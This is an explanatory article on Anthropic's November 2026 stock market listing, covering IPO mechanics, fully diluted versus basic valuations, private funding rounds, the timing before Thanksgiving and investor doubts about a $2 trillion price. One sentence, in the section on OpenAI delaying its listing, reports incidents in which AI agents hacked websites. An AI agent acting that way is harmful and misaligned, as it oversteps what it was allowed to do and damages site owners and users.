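# Anthropic's November 2026 stock market listing and the $2 trillion valuation

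## What Anthropic is and how a company goes public

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco. It makes Claude, a family of AI models that write text and software and can carry out long tasks on a computer. Seven former employees of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in 2021. They include Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, who is president and chairs the board. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose and the people it affects alongside its shareholders' returns. In November 2026 it held an initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of a company's shares to the general public, after which the shares trade on an exchange.

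Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, and much of it depends on how heavily they use the models. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, describes the three product lines that the company reported to US regulators. Claude Platform is for firms that build their own software on top of the models. Claude Code writes, tests and debugs programs. Claude Cowork does office work, reading files and operating other applications, and Anthropic began merging it with the ordinary Claude chat application in September 2026. Anthropic usually bills by the token, a small piece of text or other data that a model processes, so a firm whose programmers run Claude Code all day pays far more than one whose staff ask it an occasional question. Rijo reports 11,900 customers spending more than $100,000, while office users on the Enterprise plan who don't write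 code average less than $75 a month. More than 40% of revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*.

Anthropic went public because its business needs a lot of money up front. Training and running its models takes compute (chips, data centres and cloud services), and the company typically signs contracts for it 12 to 18 months ahead. In a filing quoted in ABC News' *What to know before Anthropic goes public* (2026), Anthropic called building such systems "one of the most important and capital-intensive endeavors in history".

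### From a confidential draft to the first trade

Unless an exemption applies, a company in the United States must register a sale of shares with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the securities regulator, before offering them to the public. It usually registers on Form S-1, most of which is a prospectus describing the company's business, accounts and risks for potential buyers.

A company can keep the first version of its registration statement private. Congress created this route for "emerging growth companies", which today means companies with less than $1.235 billion in revenue. Anthropic, with $4.6 billion in 2025, was too big to qualify, but it could use a parallel arrangement that the SEC's staff opened to larger companies in 2017. Under the SEC's *Draft Registration Statement Processing Procedures Expanded*, the company must promise in its cover letter to publish its registration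 statement and earlier drafts at least 15 days before any roadshow, when managers and banks present the company to investors and collect orders. The SEC kept that condition when it later widened the arrangement, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The firm also warned its clients that the confidentiality Congress wrote into law for smaller companies does not cover larger ones, which should request confidential treatment separately. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a draft. It had not set a price or a number of shares, and said the step gave it "the option to go public".

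SEC staff then review the filing for statements that conflict with disclosure rules or accounting standards, and for passages too thin or unclear to be useful. They send comments and the company revises. The review covers only disclosure. The SEC's *Updated Investor Bulletin*, a guide to IPOs for ordinary investors, says that the staff do not judge whether an offering is a good investment, and that a completed review does not guarantee an accurate prospectus. The SEC waits at least 20 business days after clearing the offering before it publishes the correspondence, which for Anthropic meant mid-December 2026 at the earliest.

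The company then files publicly, as Anthropic did on 26 October. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) leaves the number of shares and the price range blank, which is normal at this stage, and a company fills them in by amendment. Anthropic's first amendment, on 2 November, added third-quarter results. Its second, on 10 November, offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. That day was the fifteenth after the public filing, and so the first on which Anthropic could hold a roadshow.

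A price range is a starting point for negotiation. During the roadshow, the underwriters (the investment banks that manage and sell the offering) ask their clients how many shares they would buy and at what price, and record the answers in an order book. Anthropic had 22 underwriters, led by Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley. Strong orders let a company price its shares above the range or sell more than it had planned, while weak orders can lead it to price them below the range or sell fewer. The company sets the final price after the banks make a recommendation.

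The banks have reasons to want both a high offering price and a low one. Their fee is typically a percentage of that price, so a high price pays them more. But they also have to sell every share, mostly to funds and wealthy clients they will want to sell to again, and those clients like a price low enough for the shares to jump on the first day of trading. Each dollar of that jump is a dollar per share that the company might have raised. Members of the public mostly can't buy at the offering price and have to wait to buy from whoever resells on the exchange.

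The last steps take about two days. The SEC declares the registration effective, which permits the sale, and the company and its banks set the price. For Anthropic, both happened on 18 November. Trading opened on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November. Once trading starts, buyers and sellers set the price, which can differ widely from the one in the prospectus. The offering closed on 20 November, when the underwriters paid for the shares and received them. The company receives the money for new shares, while existing holders keep the proceeds from any of their own shares they sell in the offering. Existing holders sold only about 24 million of the 980 million shares in Anthropic's final deal, according to figures Anthropic (2026) gave at pricing.

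### The underwriters' option and the lock-up

An IPO usually includes an option for the underwriters to buy extra shares from the company at the offering price, less their discount. Anthropic gave its underwriters 30 days to buy up to 147 million extra shares, 15% of the 980 million in the main offering.

The banks' option to buy extra shares from the company serves mainly to steady the price. The banks sell investors 1,127 million shares, but the company has so far agreed to deliver only 980 million, so the banks owe another 147 million. If the stock trades above the offering price, they use the option to buy the missing shares from the company. If it trades below, they can buy the shares for less on the exchange, which adds demand when the price is weak. According to the SEC's bulletin, a stock may fall well below its offering price once this kind of support ends.

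Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that its banks had used the whole option by the closing. At $83 a share, this added about $12.2 billion to the sale. It also settled the banks' 147-million-share shortfall on the second day of trading, so covering that shortfall was no longer a reason for them to buy shares in the market if the price fell later.

A lock-up temporarily limits the supply of shares for sale after an IPO. Founders, employees and early investors usually own far more of a company than the public buys in the IPO, and the price might collapse if they could all sell on the first morning. They therefore agree beforehand not to sell for a set period, most often 180 days according to the SEC, and the company must disclose the terms in its prospectus. Because only a small fraction of the shares trade at first, the price can rise steeply in a popular offering. When the lock-up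 ends, the price can fall because a large block of stock becomes available at once.

Anthropic replaced the single date with a series of dates on which insiders could sell shares. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) lists the first of these, as they stood in the amendment of 10 November. Employees and some other insiders could sell a limited part of their holdings from the first trading day after the date of the prospectus. Further batches could follow 27, 48, 62 and 76 days after that date, and more after later earnings reports. This schedule avoids releasing all the shares at once, but creates more dates on which new supply may reach the market.

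### Two ways to value the same company

A listed company's valuation is its share price multiplied by its number of shares. The price is easy to look up, but the number of shares is harder to determine because a company has normally promised shares beyond those that already exist.

Take an invented company with 1 billion shares trading at $10. Its basic valuation, which counts only the shares that already exist, is

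1 billion × $10 = $10 billion.

Suppose it could also have to issue 300 million more, to employees who hold stock options or share awards, to lenders whose notes convert into stock, or out of shares it has set aside for such uses. The fully diluted valuation includes these:

1.3 billion × $10 = $13 billion.

The business and the price are the same in both lines, but a shareholder's percentage of the company differs. Someone with 13 million shares owns 1.3% on the first count and 1% on the second.

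The larger figure leaves out anything the company gets in return for the new shares. If all 300 million were options that let employees buy at $4, the company would collect $1.2 billion when employees used them, enough to buy back 120 million shares at $10. An analyst who subtracted those would count 1.18 billion shares and value the company at $11.8 billion. In headlines, "fully diluted" usually means the higher number, without this adjustment.

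This distinction helps explain why reports in November gave different valuations for Anthropic. For the same range of $70 to $78 a share, EconoTimes put the target valuation at $1.02 trillion and ABC News at $1.4 trillion. Dividing each by $78 gives about 13.1 billion and 17.9 billion shares. The smaller count is close to the 13.4 billion that existed after the offering, a number that MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) takes from the prospectus. The larger count only makes sense if it includes several billion promised shares.

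### Run-rate revenue, operating loss and net loss

Three terms from the accounts come up throughout the story of the listing, and reporters have muddled all of them at times.

Run-rate revenue is the revenue of a recent short period scaled up to a year, so a company that sold $1 billion last month has a run rate of $12 billion. A fast-growing company's run rate is much higher than its revenue in any past year. In May 2026, Anthropic disclosed a run rate of $47 billion, equivalent to about $3.9 billion in a single month. Quartz (2026) reported this figure and compared it with $10 billion in annual revenue for the year before. Audited revenue for 2025 was $4.6 billion, so the $10 billion was probably also a run rate, from around the end of that year.

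A company has an operating loss when the costs of running the business exceed its revenue. A net loss also includes every other item, such as interest, taxes and changes in the book value of financial instruments. The two are usually similar in size, but in the first nine months of 2026 Anthropic had an operating loss of $1.3 billion and a net loss of $104.0 billion. Strauss and O'Reilly trace $94.3 billion of the net loss to convertible notes and similar contracts, under which Anthropic owed investors shares. Those shares became more valuable as the company's valuation rose, and under accounting rules Anthropic had to record the increase as a loss, although no cash left the company. ABC News took the $80.7 billion net loss for the first half of the year as an indication of how much Anthropic was spending, but the operating loss for those six months was about $0.7 billion.

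### The outcome

In October 2026, press reports said Anthropic would go public the following month at a valuation of up to $2 trillion. It went public in November at $83 a share, above its planned price range. That price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion on a fully diluted basis, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026), which cites Axios, or roughly $1.1 trillion counting only existing shares. The $1.5 trillion figure was a quarter below the highest valuation reported in October, but more than 50% above the $965 billion at which private investors had valued Anthropic in May. SpaceX, the rocket and AI company, had gone public in June at a higher valuation, $1.77 trillion, but Anthropic raised more money, according to Oreskovic's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (2026).

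## From private funding to a confidential filing, 2021 to September 2026

Until November 2026 Anthropic raised its money privately, by selling new shares to venture capital firms, investment funds and big technology companies in a series of funding rounds labelled by letter. The buyers in each round agree a price per share with the company, and headlines usually give the fully diluted valuation at that price. These valuations are "post-money", meaning they include the cash just raised. When Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion, investors valued the business at $900 billion before their investment.

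### The private rounds

Anthropic raised about $125 million in its first round, in May 2021, at a valuation of about $623 million. Those figures come from *Anthropic stock*, a page where the share-trading platform Forge estimates valuations from companies' filed charters. The early backers included Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and former Google head Eric Schmidt. Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the crypto exchange FTX, invested in the second round, at a valuation of about $4 billion.

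Google and Amazon soon became far bigger backers. Data Center Dynamics counted $300 million from Google in 2022, $2 billion in 2023 and another $1 billion in January 2025, plus about $8 billion from Amazon. The table uses Forge's estimates up to 2024 and Anthropic's own announcements after that.

| Date | Sum raised | Valuation | Run-rate revenue stated at the time | Valuation as a multiple of run rate |
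|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | $125 million | $0.6 billion | | |
| By February 2023 | $982 million | $4.0 billion | | |
| May 2023 | $446 million | $4.6 billion | | |
| October 2023 | $1.05 billion | $14.6 billion | | |
| March 2024 | $270 million | $18.4 billion | | |
| November 2024 | $2.8 billion | $41.1 billion | | |
| March 2025 | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion | about $1 billion | 62 |
| September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | over $5 billion | 37 |
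| February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | $14 billion | 27 |
| May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | over $47 billion | 21 |

The multiple for March 2025 is probably too high. Anthropic (2025) gave no run rate when it announced that round, and the $1 billion is the run rate at the start of the year, which Anthropic (2025) published six months after the round. Even so, the multiple clearly fell. On these figures, the valuation rose almost sixteenfold between March 2025 and May 2026 while the run rate rose about 47-fold, so investors were paying roughly a third as much for each dollar of sales. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) said its run rate had grown more than tenfold in each of the past three years, and it more than tripled in the next three months.

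The round of 28 May 2026 was the largest by a wide margin, and it put Anthropic's valuation above OpenAI's $852 billion for the first time. The investment firms Altimeter Capital, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital led it. According to Anthropic (2026), large cloud companies had already promised $15 billion of the $65 billion, including $5 billion from Amazon. The memory chip makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix also invested, and Anthropic expected those relationships to help it expand its supply of compute.

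According to Forge's breakdown of the round, investors paid $589.01 a share for $59.5 billion of the stock, but the other $5.5 billion bought shares at $20.93 and $50.48, prices from much earlier in the company's life. Those roughly 163 million shares were worth about $96 billion at the new price. Holders of old convertible notes were probably turning them into stock on terms fixed years before. Contracts of that kind produced most of the very large net loss that Anthropic later reported for 2026.

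Anthropic evidently split its shares after pricing them at $589.01 and before going public at $83, with roughly ten new shares replacing each old one. At $589.01 a share, a $965 billion company has about 1.6 billion shares, whereas the November valuations imply about 18 billion.

### What the $965 billion price assumed

A multiple of 21 makes sense only if the company keeps growing fast and eventually turns a good part of its revenue into cash. In *Anthropic*, a note for the data company PitchBook, Rolfes (2026) worked backwards from the $965 billion to calculate how fast Anthropic would need to grow until 2030 and how much of its revenue it would need to keep as cash by then.

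Rolfes assumed that shareholders want a return of 12% a year and that, after 2030, the company's free cash flow (the cash left after running costs, taxes and investment) grows by 3% a year indefinitely. A simplified version of the sum runs as follows. If free cash flow in 2030 is F, the company at the end of that year is worth

F × 1.03 ÷ (0.12 − 0.03) ≈ 11.4 × F.

An investor in 2026 has to wait about four years for that. Discounting at 12% a year divides the value by 1.12⁴, or about 1.57, which leaves roughly 7.27 × F. Setting that equal to $965 billion gives an F of about $133 billion, within Rolfes's range of $120 billion to $135 billion.

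The revenue needed to produce that cash depends on gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, which for an AI company are mostly compute. Rolfes estimated that a mature company with a gross margin of 40% to 50% could keep 30% to 35% of its revenue as free cash flow. It would then need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030 to produce $120 billion to $135 billion in cash. Starting from $50 billion, revenue would have to grow by 62% to 73% a year for four years. Anthropic had been growing much faster than that, but no software company had kept up such a pace at that size.

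Rolfes also estimated what Anthropic would be worth if things went better or worse.

| Case | Gross margin | 2030 revenue | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bear | under 35% | $150–200 billion | $180–290 billion |
| Base | 40–50% | $250–350 billion | $550–875 billion |
| Path implied by the May price | 40–50% | $345–450 billion | $965 billion |
| Bull | 55% or more | $400–500 billion | $1.15–1.65 trillion |

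The May investors had therefore paid more than the top of PitchBook's base case. The base case and the path implied by the price had the same margins, so they differed only in Anthropic's 2030 sales, which no prospectus could settle. A valuation of $2 trillion, which some investors were mentioning by September, was higher than anything in the table. Part of the gap may reflect news that came after June. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in a Bloomberg story that Anthropic's run rate had reached $65 billion by the end of July. The company had told investors to expect a little over $50 billion.

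The margin was easier to check. Anthropic had spent 71 cents on compute for each dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2026 and projected 56 cents for the second. Rolfes read these as gross margins of 29% and 44%, though this treats compute as the only direct cost. Anthropic was also renting a large data centre called Colossus from SpaceX, at a discount until July and for $1.25 billion a month afterwards. Some of the second-quarter improvement might disappear when the discount ended, so Rolfes called the third quarter the real test.

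Rolfes also doubted the revenue figures. The $47 billion was a run rate, and revenue booked in 2026 would probably be $35 billion to $44 billion. Anthropic also counted all customer spending on Claude through cloud marketplaces, including the cloud companies' share. Excluding that share and sales to Google and Amazon, which were also investors in Anthropic, Rolfes thought "real" revenue might be $25 billion to $35 billion, which would put the multiple at 28 to 39. Rolfes still rated Anthropic the best AI company then preparing to go public, because so much of its revenue came from businesses with large and growing accounts.

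### The decision to list

Anthropic had been preparing to go public for months before it filed. In late 2025 the Financial Times reported that it had hired the law firm Wilson Sonsini to start work on an IPO and was seeking a $300 billion valuation, according to Asianet Newsable. By the spring of 2026 the company was considering listing in the fourth quarter, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Considers Fourth-Quarter IPO*. It sent its confidential draft to the SEC on 1 June, four days after announcing the $965 billion round.

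Anthropic gave no reasons that day beyond wanting the option to go public, and said the offering would depend on market conditions. Fiegerman (2026) pointed out in the Bloomberg report *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO after raising $65 billion* that a listed company can raise money from the widest possible range of investors, and that its employees and early backers can sell their shares more easily.

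The first of those reasons applies even to a company that had just raised $65 billion without a listing. That round was about half of the $126.8 billion that Anthropic had raised in total, by PitchBook's count. The company had yet to produce any free cash flow overall, and its costs were rising with its sales. A company that expects to need such sums again has good reason to want more buyers for its shares, and after an IPO it can sell more of them to the public.

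It also mattered whether Anthropic listed before OpenAI. Both companies would seek money from many of the same funds, some of which might be able to buy shares in only one. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* argued that the first to list would have first access to that money and set the price against which investors judged the other.

In June, Anthropic expected second-quarter revenue of $10.9 billion, more than double the first quarter's, and its first operating profit, of $559 million. Preliminary figures later put revenue at more than $11.5 billion. Rolfes warned that the profit figure left out the cost of paying staff in shares, which could be between $500 million and $1.5 billion a quarter, and that standard accounting might show a loss. The accounts Anthropic later published showed an operating loss for the first half of the year.

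### SpaceX lists and OpenAI waits

SpaceX went public before either of them. Elon Musk's rocket company had bought xAI, his AI company, earlier in the year, so investors treated its IPO partly as a test of demand for AI stocks. On 11 June it sold 555,555,555 shares at $135 each, raising $75 billion, and gave its underwriters an option to buy another 83.3 million, according to Michigan Public's *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO* (2026). With the option, the total came to $85.7 billion. Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, set the previous record in 2019, when it raised $25.6 billion, or $29.4 billion with its underwriters' option.

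SpaceX's $1.77 trillion valuation is a basic one, based on 13.08 billion shares outstanding (Geo News, 2026, carrying a Reuters report). The comparable figure for Anthropic in November is the $1.1 trillion on existing shares, so SpaceX was about 60% more valuable when it listed. Using Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation, which is based on a full share count, makes the gap look much smaller than it was.

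SpaceX's shares jumped at first and then fell quickly, which seems to have made OpenAI more hesitant to list. Rolfes dates OpenAI's confidential filing to 8 June, a week after Anthropic's, with Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley leading the work. OpenAI had been aiming to list in the autumn, but by 25 June the New York Times was reporting that the company was leaning towards 2027 and that the SpaceX IPO was a top consideration.

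Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Fortune on 11 September that the company would not go public in 2026. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reports that he called it "an ill-advised moment to go public" because of recent developments in AI safety. He said OpenAI had work to do on safety and alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), and on how the industry and governments could cooperate. He added that it might have to make decisions that were not obviously good for its shareholders. His remarks followed several incidents in which AI agents hacked websites. Altman was also suggesting that the leading companies might soon agree to slow down.

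The argument has some force, since a company that may need to pause its best product will find a pause harder to explain to thousands of new shareholders. But OpenAI was already leaning towards 2027 in June, when the reported concern was the market, so safety is unlikely to be the whole explanation. OpenAI could also afford to wait, because it had raised $122 billion in its latest private round, according to Forge. Dario Amodei had similar worries, and on 12 September, the day after Altman's interview, he called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly, but Anthropic went on preparing its IPO.

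OpenAI's withdrawal allowed Anthropic to list first, an advantage that commentators had considered very valuable in June. It also removed a risk that Rolfes had described. If both companies had published their accounts that autumn and OpenAI's margins had been much lower, investors might have decided that Anthropic's margins were a temporary exception and valued the company lower. Investors would now have to value Anthropic without its closest rival's accounts for comparison.

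### The slip to November

In early September, Anthropic postponed its prospectus, which it had planned to publish within days, according to people whom Reuters interviewed for Gulf Times' *Anthropic IPO launch said to shift towards mid-October* (2026). They now expected Anthropic to publish the prospectus in late September, start marketing in mid-October at the earliest, and list just before the US midterm elections in early November.

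Part of the explanation was a $15 billion revolving credit facility that Anthropic was arranging, which would let it borrow, repay and borrow again up to that limit. Once Anthropic had signed, it was to meet analysts, including those at the lending banks. Companies usually leave a few weeks between those meetings and the publication of a prospectus. Anthropic expected to need less time because the analysts already knew it well, but each step still had to wait for the one before. The Next Web's *Anthropic will reportedly list days before the US midterm elections* explains why the loan mattered to buyers of the stock. Other companies had borrowed tens of billions of dollars to build chips and data centres for Anthropic, and none of that debt was on Anthropic's balance sheet, whereas the credit facility would be in its own name.

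Two weeks later, on 18 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic had moved its IPO again, from October to November, according to a Chinese summary of the story, 观点新媒体's *Anthropic推迟IPO至11月 考虑IPO前推新模型应战OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI had just released a new model, Astra, and some of Anthropic's advisers thought a November date would give the company time to show investors its third-quarter results. Anthropic was also considering releasing a new model before the IPO.

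The advisers' reasoning was sensible, but the third quarter ended on 30 September, so it included less than a month of competition from Astra. Its results could therefore provide little evidence of whether customers would switch. The quarter did include three months of Colossus at full price, the test that Rolfes had proposed in June.

Waiting for the third-quarter figures also meant that investors would see them before buying shares, and the figures were somewhat disappointing. After Anthropic gave investors its third-quarter revenue in October, The Information's *Did Anthropic Miss Its Peak IPO Moment?* said the company seemed to have waited too long, because growth had slowed since the second quarter, which would probably limit the valuation. An October listing might have brought a higher price, but its investors would have learned of the slowdown within weeks of buying.

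## The October plan to list before Thanksgiving

On 1 October 2026 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people, that Anthropic could begin its roadshow as early as the week of 9 November and wanted its shares to be trading before Thanksgiving on 26 November. The dates could still move, but these people expected a listing by the end of the year at the latest. Bloomberg also reported plans for an investor day, which took place on 14 October. 李's *Anthropic被曝冲刺感恩节前2万亿估值IPO，最快11月中路演*, a Chinese account of the story, mentions an earlier Bloomberg report that Anthropic expected to raise at least as much as SpaceX, which meant at least $75 billion. At a $2 trillion valuation, that is only about 4% of the shares, and even a $100 billion sale would have been 5%.

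None of this came from Anthropic. By then the company had announced only one step towards an IPO, its confidential filing of 1 June, and had given no price, size or date. Some of the outlets that repeated the story made it sound firmer than it was. *Anthropic confirms IPO in November with a $2tn valuation* (Kitson, 2026) relied on documents leaked to Reuters and cited no confirmation from the company. *Anthropic targets pre-Thanksgiving IPO launch, despite warning of AI's 'existential risks'* (Wheatley, 2026) opened with a "new target date of Nov. 9" for going public, but later explained that marketing might start that week.

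Bloomberg's sources were right about both the timetable and the size of the IPO. Anthropic (2026) announced the start of its roadshow on 10 November, and trading began nine days later. At $83 a share, the IPO came to $81.3 billion, or $93.5 billion with the underwriters' option. It was larger than SpaceX's with or without the option.

### A narrow window

Under the SEC's 15-day rule, Anthropic's public filing of 26 October allowed it to start marketing on 10 November at the earliest.

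According to Wheatley, Reuters reported in late September that Anthropic would most likely wait until just after the US midterm elections on 3 November. An election can move the whole stock market in a day, and a company collecting orders would rather not have its price depend on the result. Waiting had little downside for Anthropic, because the 15-day period could overlap with the election.

The later limit was Thanksgiving, when American exchanges close and, as 李 notes, business in the capital markets slows down. The last trading day before the holiday was Wednesday 25 November. Anthropic's actual roadshow took seven trading days, including the day of pricing, and one of that length had to start by 16 November for the shares to trade on the 25th. Counting back 15 days from the day after the election and from 16 November gives a window of nine working days, from 20 to 30 October, for Anthropic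 to publish its filing. If it missed that window, it would have to sell shares in the few weeks before Christmas or wait for 2027.

### Who said $2 trillion

The $2 trillion figure predates the choice of November for the listing. In August, six of Anthropic's backers told the Financial Times that they expected an October IPO at that valuation, according to *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026). The backers already owned shares, so they stood to benefit from a high valuation.

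By the end of September, some investment banks were using a figure of $2 trillion in early conversations, while two large investors in listed companies thought $1.5 trillion was more realistic. These figures come from a report in The Information, which 龙 summarises in Chinese in *AI估值分歧加剧！Anthropic IPO*. Banks have a reason to start high when they want a company's business. Bloomberg's story of 1 October is better evidence for the upper end, because its range of $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion came from prospective buyers, who normally gain nothing by suggesting a higher price. But some large mutual funds had bought Anthropic shares privately at much lower prices, and 龙 suggests that this could make them more tolerant of an expensive IPO.

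It is less clear that Anthropic itself ever wanted a $2 trillion valuation. Vinn (2026) wrote for Reuters on 14 October, in *Anthropic's Q3 revenue surges 45% to nearly $17 billion*, that the company was targeting more than that, but did not give a source for the figure.

These valuations were probably fully diluted. November's price range implies about 17.9 billion shares, so $2 trillion would be about $112 a share and $1.5 trillion about $84. Anthropic sold shares at $83, so the two sceptical investors in The Information's report were very close.

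### What a $2 trillion price required

The latest run rate known on 1 October was $65 billion, which Bloomberg had reported for the end of July. A $2 trillion valuation is 31 times that. Dina's August article put the multiple at 43, using the $47 billion Anthropic disclosed in May. The research firm Sacra puts the October run rate at $80 billion, which lowers the multiple to 25.

Investors in the May round had paid about 21 times run-rate revenue. At that multiple, Anthropic would have been worth $1.33 trillion on its July run-rate revenue and $1.64 trillion on October's. Buyers would have paid roughly the May multiple at a $1.5 trillion valuation and more at $2 trillion, even though the multiple had been falling since 2025 and growth had begun to slow.

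Profit gives a stricter test. A price-to-earnings ratio is a company's valuation divided by its yearly profit, and large, established companies often trade at 20 to 25 times earnings. At 25 times, the profit that would support $2 trillion is

$2 trillion ÷ 25 = $80 billion a year.

That is as much as Anthropic's entire run-rate revenue in October, before it had paid for any compute or staff.

| Valuation | Multiple of $65 billion run rate | Multiple of $80 billion run rate | Yearly profit needed at 25 times earnings | Yearly profit needed at 20 times earnings |
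|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.5 trillion | 23 | 19 | $60 billion | $75 billion |
| $1.8 trillion | 28 | 23 | $72 billion | $90 billion |
| $2 trillion | 31 | 25 | $80 billion | $100 billion |

Nobody expected such profits soon, and investors who have to wait for them also want a return for waiting. Suppose they want 12% a year for four years, the rate that Rolfes used in the PitchBook note on the May round. A company bought at $2 trillion then has to be worth

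$2 trillion × 1.12⁴ ≈ $3.15 trillion

in 2030. At 25 times earnings this takes a profit of about $126 billion. If Anthropic could keep 30% of its revenue as profit, it would need revenue of $420 billion, and to get there from $80 billion it would have to grow by about 51% a year. The same sum for a purchase at $1.5 trillion gives revenue of $315 billion and growth of 41% a year. On these assumptions the lower price needed only the 2030 revenue of Rolfes's base case, while the higher one needed that of the bull case.

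Even this calculation is generous, because it assumes that buyers in 2030 will still pay 25 times earnings. Rolfes assumed growth of only 3% a year after 2030, which makes the company worth about 11 times its free cash flow in 2030. On that model, a price of $2 trillion in 2026 requires free cash flow of about $275 billion in 2030, more than double what the May price required. Four years of good results would therefore not justify $2 trillion if growth then stopped.

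In early November, analysts interviewed for *Anthropic's third quarter results mean IPO math and history are not on its side* (Shao, 2026) similarly thought a lot had to go right for buyers to beat the market, even at a price below $1.5 trillion.

### The argument among investors

People who defended the high price mostly pointed to growth. Second-quarter revenue was more than 14 times the $787 million of a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue passed $11.5bn, up more than 14-fold*. The venture investor Tunguz considered how long Anthropic would take to pass the chip maker Nvidia and become the most valuable company in the world. Nvidia was worth $4.8 trillion, or 22 times its yearly revenue. Tunguz estimated Anthropic could pass it with yearly revenue of $200 billion, which would take three years if growth continued, four if it slowed steadily and seven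 if it quickly fell to normal rates.

At Nvidia's multiple, a run rate of $80 billion is worth $1.76 trillion, so $2 trillion doesn't look absurd by comparison. But Nvidia already keeps a large part of its revenue as profit, and using its multiple assumes that Anthropic's margins will one day be similar, which was the main thing in doubt.

Demand from businesses was another argument. According to Anthropic's IPO website, 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over the past year, more than twelve times as many as a year earlier. But the leaked prospectus showed that two unnamed customers had brought in almost a quarter of revenue in 2025, and that many large customers had no long-term contract and could easily switch to another supplier, Kitson reported. Kitson mentions speculation that one of the two was Cursor, a maker of programming software that SpaceX's AI business, a competitor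 of Anthropic, had since bought.

Scarcity probably helped too. OpenAI was staying private, so investors on the American exchanges had few other ways to buy a leading AI developer without also buying a search engine or a rocket business. SpaceX had shown that the public would pay for a similar company. By the end of September its shares were about 10% above their IPO price, which valued it at roughly $2 trillion, according to 龙.

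Investors in listed companies were more careful. Evan Skorpen, who manages listed shares at Lead Edge Capital, told The Information that venture capitalists tend to ask what a company could be worth if everything goes well. Owners of listed stock have to live with daily changes in its price, so they think more about what could go wrong. Samantha Lau, a chief investment officer at the fund manager AllianceBernstein, said that any company going public had to set a reasonable price and that she hadn't seen one do so yet. Lau liked what AI agents could do and thought they might eventually repay the spending on chips and data centres, but she worried about who would pay for it all until then, with interest rates rising. Anthropic had lost more than $8 billion on its operations in 2025 and had committed to spending over $500 billion on compute and infrastructure.

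OpenAI's recovery strengthened the sceptics' case. Its newest model was winning business customers, and it was in early talks to raise about $30 billion at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion, according to 李. Anthropic might have to compete with OpenAI for investors' money that autumn, even though only Anthropic was going public. A fund that could invest in OpenAI at $1.4 trillion also had good reason to question Anthropic's $2 trillion valuation.

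### The investor day

Dario Amodei and Krishna Rao, the finance chief, met investors at Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco on 14 October. Vinn and Sen (2026) report in *Exclusive-Investors temper Anthropic IPO valuation expectations over revenue growth slowdown, sources say* that most attendees were the company's most prominent investors. Anthropic published nothing that day, but attendees soon passed on the main figures, which were revenue of $4.7 billion in the first quarter, $11.6 billion in the second and $16.8 billion in the third. The Financial Times, Reuters and Bloomberg all reported the same third-quarter figure, according to Dina (2026) in *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*. Third-quarter revenue in the final accounts was slightly higher, at $17.0 billion.

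Anthropic also told the investors that it had made an adjusted profit and taken in more cash than it paid out during the quarter. Its adjusted operating margin for the year so far was 11%, according to 杨宸's *Anthropic估值预期承压*, another Chinese summary of The Information's reporting. Companies choose which costs to leave out of adjusted profit, and Anthropic left out large ones such as paying staff in shares. On the standard measure, it had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, according to Sacra's reading of the prospectus.

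Early reports said attendees had left in good spirits. A day later Vinn and Sen described some of them as disappointed, because revenue had grown 45% in the third quarter after more than doubling in the second. Both accounts rely on a handful of people, and both may be accurate, since a shareholder can like a company's prospects and still think $2 trillion is too much. People hoping to buy in the IPO also had a reason to tell a reporter that the valuation was too high.

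Percentage growth usually slows as a company gets bigger, but Anthropic had also added fewer dollars of revenue, $5.2 billion in the third quarter against $6.9 billion in the second. Growth of 45% a quarter would still more than quadruple revenue in a year. Demand for Claude Code had driven the spring's jump, and by the autumn Anthropic faced price competition from OpenAI and added pressure from freely available models and new ones from Google and Meta, according to 杨宸. Anthropic also estimated that 5% to 7% of its existing revenue was connected with distillation, in which other companies train their own models on Claude's output, and it expected that income to fall in the fourth quarter.

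Jeffrey Favuzza of the investment bank Jefferies thought Wall Street probably expected a run rate of at least $80 billion and hoped for more than $105 billion by the end of the year. If Sacra's October figure is right, Anthropic had only just reached the lower figure and would have to grow another 31% in under three months to reach $105 billion.

After the meeting, a valuation of $1.5 trillion, which two cautious investors had suggested in September, became a common estimate. Three people told Vinn and Sen that some attendees were now discussing roughly that figure, and 杨宸 reports that others wanted the banks to go even lower. AI stocks were falling that week, which probably contributed. By the time Anthropic named a price range in November, the valuations under discussion had briefly dropped to around $1 trillion, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. The top of the range valued the company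 at $1.4 trillion.

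## A weak market for new shares and warnings of an AI bubble

While Anthropic prepared its IPO, other companies were postponing theirs. The best known was Oura, which makes rings that track sleep and health. It had finished its roadshow and planned to sell 50 million shares at $40 to $44 each, but it postponed the sale on 29 September 2026, hours before it was due to set the price. Primack (2026), in *Smart-ring maker Oura delays $2 billion IPO*, counted this as the third official postponement of the month and said that other companies had delayed informally.

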